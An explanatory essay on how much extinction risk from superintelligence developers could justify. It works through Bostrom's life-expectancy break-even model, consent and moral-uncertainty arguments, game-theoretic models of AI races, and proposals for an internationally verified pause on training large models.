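Someone who thinks a bar of 1 percent is wrong has many alternatives, some far higher and some far lower. A developer that cares only about how long people alive today will live could accept a 97 percent risk of extinction, while one that also cares about everyone who might be born later might have to refuse a risk of 1 in 50,000.

### Life expectancy as the measure

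The 97 percent figure comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make human extinction an academic subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

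The simplest version of the model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would find ways to stop ageing, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as

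x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

In the break-even formula, the benefit is 1,360 extra years and the loss is 40 years, so the loss is 1/34 of the benefit.

The general formula allows for any death rates and for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers a much smaller benefit, in which life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

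The limit does not depend very much on the figure of 1,400 years. If there were only a one in ten chance that a safe superintelligence would stop ageing, and people otherwise lived their usual 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77 percent. The prospects without superintelligence matter more. If ordinary medicine had an even chance of stopping ageing in time for people now alive, the limit would be 49 percent. Giving less weight to future years also lowers the limit. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a year of life count for about 3 percent less for every year that it lies in the future. With that change alone, the formula gives a limit of 44 percent.

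All these figures are limits on the risk of extinction. They don't cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of creating one could be as high as 100 percent. That may be right if only the length of life matters, but people could find life under such a system worse than death. The formula cannot represent this because it requires both quality weights to be positive.

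The model also counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which includes people whose existence depends on today's decisions. According to an opening note in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work "which might never get done", and anyone looking for the best timing overall would have to consider other factors.

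### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom's own earlier work points to a far stricter limit on risk. Häggström (2025) explains in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom's conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth is 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, and including them raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 conclusion that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

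The same estimate can go into the break-even formula. Suppose that each future person would live 73 years and that superintelligence would do nothing for them. The benefit is still 1,360 years for each of 8 billion people, but the loss is now about 7.3 × 10¹⁷ years of life, so the break-even risk falls to 0.0015 percent, or about 1 in 67,000. This result depends heavily on the number of future people, which nobody knows. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who emphasises that potentially trillions of future people are at stake. With one trillion, the break-even risk would be 13 percent, and with ten trillion, 1.5 percent.

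These calculations assume that humanity would have a long future if it never built superintelligence. But other technologies may also threaten extinction, and a safe superintelligence might protect people from them. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of lasting without superintelligence and a 95 percent chance with a safe one, someone who cared only about the long future could accept a risk of up to 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5 percent. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Concern for future generations therefore implies a very low limit on acceptable risk only if those generations would be fairly safe without AI.

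Häggström now considers the argument from future generations an impractical detour, since an AI that might kill everyone by 2030 threatens people alive now. But if Bostrom's model is right, the interests of people alive now are the best reason to take the risk. Anyone who argues for a low limit on acceptable risk without relying on future generations has to show what is wrong with that model.

### What greater wealth is worth

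Bostrom measures the benefit of superintelligence mainly in years of life. If the benefit is mainly wealth, the tolerable risk depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies this with a utility function, a curve that relates a person's consumption to their well-being. The number γ (gamma) sets how sharply the curve flattens. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, no matter how much a person consumes.

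Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity, figures he chose for illustration. Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000), and the multiple rises as they get richer. Once the multiple reaches ten, a 1 percent chance of losing that much cancels out a 10 percent gain in consumption, and people should switch the AI off.

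If γ is 1, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, it comes after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If the AI carries a yearly risk of 2 percent, nobody should run it for either value of γ, because the multiple is already six and would have to be below five.

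In a second model, all the risk comes when people first use the AI. Jones compares the welfare of society without AI, U₀, with its welfare if AI succeeds, U₁. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁. The table shows how this limit changes with γ and with what AI provides. "Longer lives" means that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

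| What AI provides if there is no catastrophe | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives, with more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

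When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Jones finds lower values of γ unappealing, because at 1 or below people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If their equivalent of γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

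Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does, because the ceiling on well-being limits the gains from wealth but not those from longer life. A developer that wants to defend a high level of acceptable risk therefore needs evidence that its system would help people live longer, not only forecasts of rapid economic growth.

In the last row of the table, where people give more weight to the future and AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent because every later generation would also live longer. This seems to contradict the idea that caring about the future calls for caution, but Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If people could eventually get the same medicine in a safer way, later generations would lose little if people refused to build now, and the case for taking such a large risk would mostly disappear. Bostrom's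 97 percent has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since people alive now cannot wait centuries.

A developer that successfully argued for a higher acceptable level of risk would still have good reason to spend heavily on getting the risk well below that level. Jones points out that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even giving no weight to future generations.

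### Consent and what people actually want

Neither Bostrom nor Jones considers whether the people at risk have agreed to take that risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. The same objection applies to Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

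Häggström acknowledges that medical consent does not transfer easily to large projects. No project that affects many people could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without vetoes some people would face risks they never accepted. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it would be wrong to call this informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence.

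Refusing to build also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, and some of them might vote for a gamble that healthy young people would reject. But most people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs more justification than failing to rescue them from an old one. If they are right, it is the developer who must obtain consent. A vote would settle who chooses the acceptable level of risk, but the voters would still have to decide what that level should be.

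Häggström thinks that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not even say 1 percent. This is a guess without survey evidence, but it points to a real gap in the model. People want things besides a long and pleasant life of their own, such as a world that continues after them. Bostrom does consider their concern for others, and argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. But this covers only concern for people who are already alive. Some people alive today may also want humanity to continue, and extinction would defeat that wish, which counts even on a view that considers only the interests of people now alive.

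Replying to critics online, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but said that a preference for the world not to end belongs in a separate, impersonal analysis. He added that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but it does not show that people are indifferent to extinction. A voter who would not pay higher taxes to help people in the year 3000 may still care a great deal whether humanity survives until then.

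### Killing 97 percent so that 3 percent can live longer

According to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One online reader gave an example of what this implies. Suppose someone could give 3 percent of people a life expectancy of 1,400 years by killing the other 97 percent immediately. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40. Under the simple model, this is as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, yet almost everyone would consider the killing an atrocity.

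The reader went further and argued that the gamble is worse than the massacre, because the 3 percent of humanity who survived the massacre could have descendants and rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody to do so. Anyone who rejects the massacre and gives even slight weight to future generations should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable. It leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed and the possibility that each extra year of life matters less than the one before. His later models include some of these factors and mostly favour short delays over an immediate launch. He also argued that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equally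 good by some measure. Random selection would give everyone the same chance of dying but leave extremely unequal results, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

The first reply is correct, but it does not remove the problem, because launching at a high risk is also the best choice in some of the later models. The reader calculated that in one of them, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 5 percent a year, it is best to launch when the risk is still 32 percent. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more useful to a government that declines to ban AI than to a company that builds it, since the company does more than allow the risk. The point about equality is a reason to prefer the gamble, but it has to outweigh the loss of any human future.

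Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own models, which treat the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lead to stricter limits. The objection is good evidence that average life expectancy alone cannot determine the acceptable level of risk. It does not establish a different limit, because the same reasoning would apply to a 1 percent risk, which corresponds to killing 80 million people.

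### Choosing when moral views disagree

In the same online discussion, Bostrom described the view that only people now alive matter as one possible component of a more plausible and complex view, and he does not assert it on its own. A developer who gives some credence to several moral views needs a way to act when those views imply very different acceptable levels of risk.

Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise gives everyone alive a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The developer can build it now or never build it. The developer gives 45 percent credence to the view that only the years lived by people now alive matter, 30 percent to the view that years lived by future people matter equally, and 25 percent to the view that nobody may impose such a risk without consent, which the developer does not have. As before, there could be 10¹⁶ future people, and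 the system would not benefit them. Only the first view favours building, because people now alive would have an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years each with the system and 40 without it.

One method is to follow the most likely view. The developer would then build, even though it has 55 percent credence in views on which building is wrong. The result also depends on how the developer divides up the views. If it separated views that discount future years of life from views that do not, its 45 percent credence in the view that favors building might split into 25 and 20. The most likely view would then be the one that counts future generations, and the developer would refuse to build, although none of its moral beliefs had changed.

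*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it, and the method averages this across views, weighted by credence, much as a developer averages risk estimates. Suppose a year of life has the same value on both views that count years. Building gains 1,080 years for each of 8 billion people on the view limited to people now alive, but causes an expected loss about 17,000 times as large on the view that includes future generations. After weighting by credence, the loss is about 11,000 times the gain, even before the developer considers consent.

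A developer who thinks the two views behind the 97 percent and 0.0015 percent bars are equally likely to be right should average the gains and losses, not the bars themselves. That gives a break-even risk of 0.003 percent, which is close to the stricter bar and far below the bars' midpoint of about 49 percent.

One high-stakes view can therefore dominate the decision. The developer would still have to refuse with only a 1 in 30,000 credence that future generations count equally. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A defender of the method can reply that a small chance of doing something enormously wrong is a good reason to hold back. But an even less likely view may involve higher stakes and so determine the decision instead, and that view need not favour caution. If safe superintelligence would allow vastly more people to live, a developer with a small credence that creating happy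 people is a great good might have to build.

The figure of 17,000 depends on treating a year of life as equally valuable on both views, and it is unclear what could justify that. People who care only about those now alive may care about them more intensely, and wrongness is not measured in years on the view about consent. MacAskill and colleagues discuss variance voting for views whose stakes cannot be compared directly. This method rescales each view so that the choiceworthiness of the options varies by the same amount. With only two options, the difference in choiceworthiness between them is then the same size on every view. One could instead make the gap between the best and worst outcomes equal on every view. The table applies these scales to the same case, with positive numbers in favour of building.

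| What the scale makes equal | People now alive (45%) | Future generations (30%) | Consent (25%) | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a year of life | +1 | −17,000 | Negative, size unknown | Do not build |
| The gap between the two options | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.10, do not build |
| The gap between best and worst outcomes | +0.77 | −0.20 | −1 | +0.04, build |

On the last scale, people now alive gain 1,080 of a possible 1,400 years from building, while future generations lose only a fifth of what they could lose. Changing the scale reverses the decision, although the risk and the credences stay the same. A developer could get the answer it wants by choosing a convenient scale, so it should have to defend the scale as openly as it defends the bar.

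The third method avoids a common scale. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the idea. In this case, 45 delegates would represent people now alive, 30 future generations and 25 consent. Newberry and Ord favour a form of proportional chances voting, in which an option with 45 percent of the votes has a 45 percent chance of winning. If the delegates simply voted, there would be a 45 percent chance of building and so a 9 percent chance of extinction.

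All three groups might prefer a compromise in which they agree to build in ten years if safety research has cut the risk to 5 percent and a worldwide vote approves. The delegates for future generations would face a risk of at most 5 percent instead of 9, and the delegates for consent would get their vote. For people now alive, the lottery between building and not building is worth an average of 526 years, while building in ten years at the lower risk would be worth about 1,045. Their delegates should therefore accept the compromise if they think it has at least an even chance of leading to a launch.

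The result depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority voting, the 55 delegates who oppose building would win and have no reason to compromise. Bostrom described the parliament as a kind of metaphor that leaves details open. The parliament also helps only when the delegates have something to bargain over, and a developer that must build now or never has no compromise to offer.

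## What if other developers will build anyway?

A developer can accept both the risk estimate and the safety standard and still want to build because it expects someone else to build if it doesn't. "Others will build anyway" can mean that one developer can't stop the rest by stopping, that developers can't agree to stop together, or that states couldn't enforce an agreement if they made one. Most of the evidence people offer concerns only the first claim, so it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible or unenforceable.

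Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would prevent a catastrophe, but it is also why they want a treaty. Similarly, no country could have saved the ozone layer by giving up the harmful chemicals on its own. But Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that nearly every country took part in the treaty that phased them out.

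Gan, an economist, also finds that a lone pause may achieve more than the six-month figure suggests. A country that is behind makes much of its progress by copying, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less to copy. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If the leader spends that year on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent, when both countries race, to 29 percent. If both pause for the year, it falls only slightly further, to 27 percent. But a joint pause can continue for 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 percent, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead. These numbers come from an invented scenario in which the leader is a whole country. A single company would probably have less time, because its closest rivals may be in the same country.

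It is harder to judge whether companies can agree among themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced their support. At the end of that month, six American firms signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The executives support restraint in general but have not yet accepted a limit that would bind them. We can infer little from this about what states could enforce, because governments, unlike companies,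 can license chips, send inspectors and impose sanctions.

### Building first to keep a rival out

The usual argument for building is that a careful developer should build AI before a careless one does. Suppose a careful developer can build a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while its rival would build one with a 30 percent risk. This comparison leaves out the benefits.

If the careful developer builds and this keeps the rival from building, the total risk is 20 percent. If the careful developer holds back, the rival may hold back too. Call the chance of that h. The risk is then 0.3 × (1 − h), so building is safer only if

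0.2 < 0.3 × (1 − h), which means h < 1/3.

A developer that gives restraint a 40 percent chance of holding should therefore refrain, even though it thinks restraint will probably fail, because refraining leaves a risk of 18 percent.

The calculation assumes that building first keeps the rival from building. If both build and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent, compared with 30 percent if the careful developer refrains and the rival is certain to build. Against such a rival, the careful developer needs more than a 58 percent chance of pre-empting it before building lowers the risk. The risks may not be independent, since both systems could share a flaw, but the total cannot fall below 30 percent if both build.

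A developer might also hope to make its rival safer by publishing its safety research or showing that customers will pay for careful work. The effect would have to be large. If both build, the rival's risk must fall from 30 percent to below 12.5 percent for the total risk to be lower than if the rival had built alone.

To keep a rival out, a developer would have to persuade the rival to give up or use its own system to stop it. Gan's low figures similarly depend on the stated assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, "for example through a defensive intervention". If each country's project instead remains dangerous until it is finished, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent. No developer has yet stopped its competitors by pulling ahead of them. A superintelligence might make that possible, but a company able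 to halt every rival would itself be a serious danger.

Even when pre-emption works, it leaves a 20 percent risk, far above a 1 percent limit. The developer could claim only to have reduced the harm, and only if its estimate of its own system's risk is right. Developers are obviously tempted to think that they are the careful ones.

### Why rivals give up safety

Many later models of AI races build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Several teams race to build a transformative AI, and each chooses its level of safety once. Safety work slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team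 gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much worse it is to lose.

Suppose everybody knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability. The runner-up can still win if it chooses slightly less safety than s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can avoid being undercut only if the runner-up does at least as well by losing:

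(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which gives s ≤ Δ/e.

If losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If losers still get half the prize, the risk falls to 60 percent. The leader accepts these risks even though it knows a disaster would ruin it too.

The number of competitors also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry into more firms, with its total resources held fixed, shifts those resources towards speed. A careful developer that joins the race to make it safer may therefore also make it faster.

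In some models, a shared fear of disaster does not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the condition that determines when each side moves. Intuitively, if someone is going to build anyway and a disaster would hurt both sides equally, the prospect of disaster gives neither side a reason to let the other go first.

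These results support the claim that a lone developer cannot stop a race. They do not show that an agreement would fail, because the teams in the 2016 model cannot choose to stop. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing completely to a rival. That assumption is hard to defend when the disaster is human extinction, and the conclusion changes considerably without it.

### When a country would rather stop

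*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the first to build superintelligence wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If it paused to maximise safety, there is none. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe does C of harm to each state. Racing raises a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence weakens that advantage.

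The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. Each state does better by pausing when the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, exceeds the number shown.

| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

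In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times what a safe win is worth. If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each should pause whatever the other does. Between those figures, each prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this middle range the world of Trust.

Unequal states can end up in a world called Subversion. Suppose that, in the setting of the top row, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader should then pause even if its rival races, while the laggard should race even if the leader pauses, because this is its only realistic chance to win.

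The thresholds are low compared with the losses that would justify a strict bar. A break-even risk of 1 percent implies that a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good. That ratio and the thresholds are not measured in quite the same way, but a government that held roughly that view would pause in every row of the table. Someone who defends a 1 percent bar and also says that states are bound to race must therefore think that governments misjudge the danger or care much less about it than they should. At the other extreme, Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies makes the loss only 1/34 of the benefit, and both states would race. Doubts about a strict bar therefore tend to go along with doubts that states would hold back.

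Governments act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but they do not measure C for a president or a party leader. Roussel and colleagues also note that governments play domestic games, such as winning the next election, that may reward short-sighted choices.

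If nobody can meet the safety standard, states would have to stop permanently, which is harder to sustain than a pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. If no safe version is coming, a state that pauses has nothing to win. Suppose that a world in which neither state ever builds is worth 0 to both. A state that raced against a rival that had stopped for good would be sure to win, and its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. It would do better to stop only if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, were more than 5.7, compared with 1.6 for a pause. A government that thought extinction was 99 times as bad as winning was good would still choose to stop.

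### How firms can hold each other back

A model of a race in which each side chooses only once leaves out retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

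Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it actually is. If g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's lowers it, the two cutoffs are

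(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Permanent pacing along the threshold is stable above 0.5 and unconditional racing is stable below 1, so either can persist between the two. Firms that pace do so because each expects the other to retaliate by racing if it breaks away.

In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about restraint just by slowing down. In one example, the leader can slow until its rival catches up. If the rival races regardless, slowing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396 and racing at once gives 0.3448, so racing is better by about 1.5 percent. If the rival would also slow after catching up, slowing is the better choice for the leader.

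Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when firms think the danger is small. Little is lost if they are right, but if they underestimate the risk, they will race in a situation that called for an agreement. Faster safety research helps because it narrows the advantage of racing over pacing. With g at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But the model requires some progress on safety, so it offers little reassurance about a standard that researchers may never learn to meet.

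Secrecy makes restraint harder too. Fudenberg and Koh consider models that stay inside a company for a fixed time before rivals can see them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, knowing more about rivals' progress can raise the risk, because each team chooses only once and a team that learns it is just behind has a reason to cut corners. A firm that can keep adjusting its speed can instead use that knowledge to catch a rival that cheats. AI companies revise their plans constantly, so this second situation seems closer to theirs, and powerful models kept for internal use are a greater obstacle to restraint than their small number of users might suggest.

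### What an agreement could look like

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and sit on its governing council.

The central rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training another model of that size in the same way would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

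To check compliance, coalition members would first find the world's AI chips by tracing supply chains, requiring owners to report their holdings, looking for unusual power consumption and following up tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses other methods, such as re-running part of a declared computation and using analog measurements of chips to account for their work. Governments could sanction countries that stayed outside the coalition and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

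The part of the plan that covers chips is fairly credible, because chips are expensive and specialised and frontier training needs thousands of them. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. That ban would be harder to enforce because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

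Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the plan was technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They also wrote that the political will did not exist. If they are right on both points, states could enforce an agreement but are not willing to make one. Their unwillingness is a different objection from the claim that enforcement is impossible, and a change of government or a serious accident might end it.

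### How long an agreement could hold

An agreement does not have to catch every cheat. It has to make cheating a bad bet. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and 1 if the rival finds out and restarts. If p is the chance of detection in time, cheating does not pay when

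3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 32 percent.

This is a surprisingly modest requirement, but it concerns incentives only. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The pause becomes harder to maintain over time because both countries continue to acquire computing power, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. A follower that started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader. If it started a year later it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors would then have less time to find a violation, so the countries must pay for more inspection. In the example, after 18.9 months this cost exceeds what either country gains from cooperating.

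The agreement can last longer, for 25.5 months, if inspectors also verify that both countries do the same amount of safety research, because this makes a pause safer and therefore worth more. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. An agreement is harder to sustain between rivals of equal ability. If a secret lead of six months would be decisive, no affordable monitoring is enough, and if a lead of 12 months would be decisive, the agreement can last at most 12.4 months.

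A very high risk can also undermine deterrence. At the scenario's own 80 percent risk from racing, the leader would rather stay paused than race in response to a violation, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then works only until month 10.4.

Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates should not be taken as forecasts. The mechanism is more believable, and it points to a weakness in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which may need to last for decades. Monitoring leaves the chips in place, so if the stock keeps growing, a country that expels the inspectors after ten years can race with far more computing power than it had when it signed. A lasting agreement would probably have to limit the number of chips as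 well as their use.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe both steps in almost the same words. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

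Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump argued that rules on AI could hold back innovation, and Xi urged that people keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a general agreement on guardrails. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describing an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He added that American companies must keep their technological lead.

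None of these commitments limits how capable a system either country may train. Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips in the same week, which may slow Chinese developers but also shows how far the two governments are from opening their data centres to each other. This record is strong evidence against a treaty in the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if both leaders came to believe the risk was 20 percent, because neither has acted as if they believe that now. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

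### One mistaken developer is enough

Restraint can fail even if every developer wants to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and builds the system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With ten developers, it is 65 percent. To keep the overall chance at 10 percent with five developers, each could have only about a 2 percent chance of making the mistake.

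When several developers can each decide to build, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to AI. It also suggests that fear of falling behind could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, which would make their mistakes more likely as well as more numerous.

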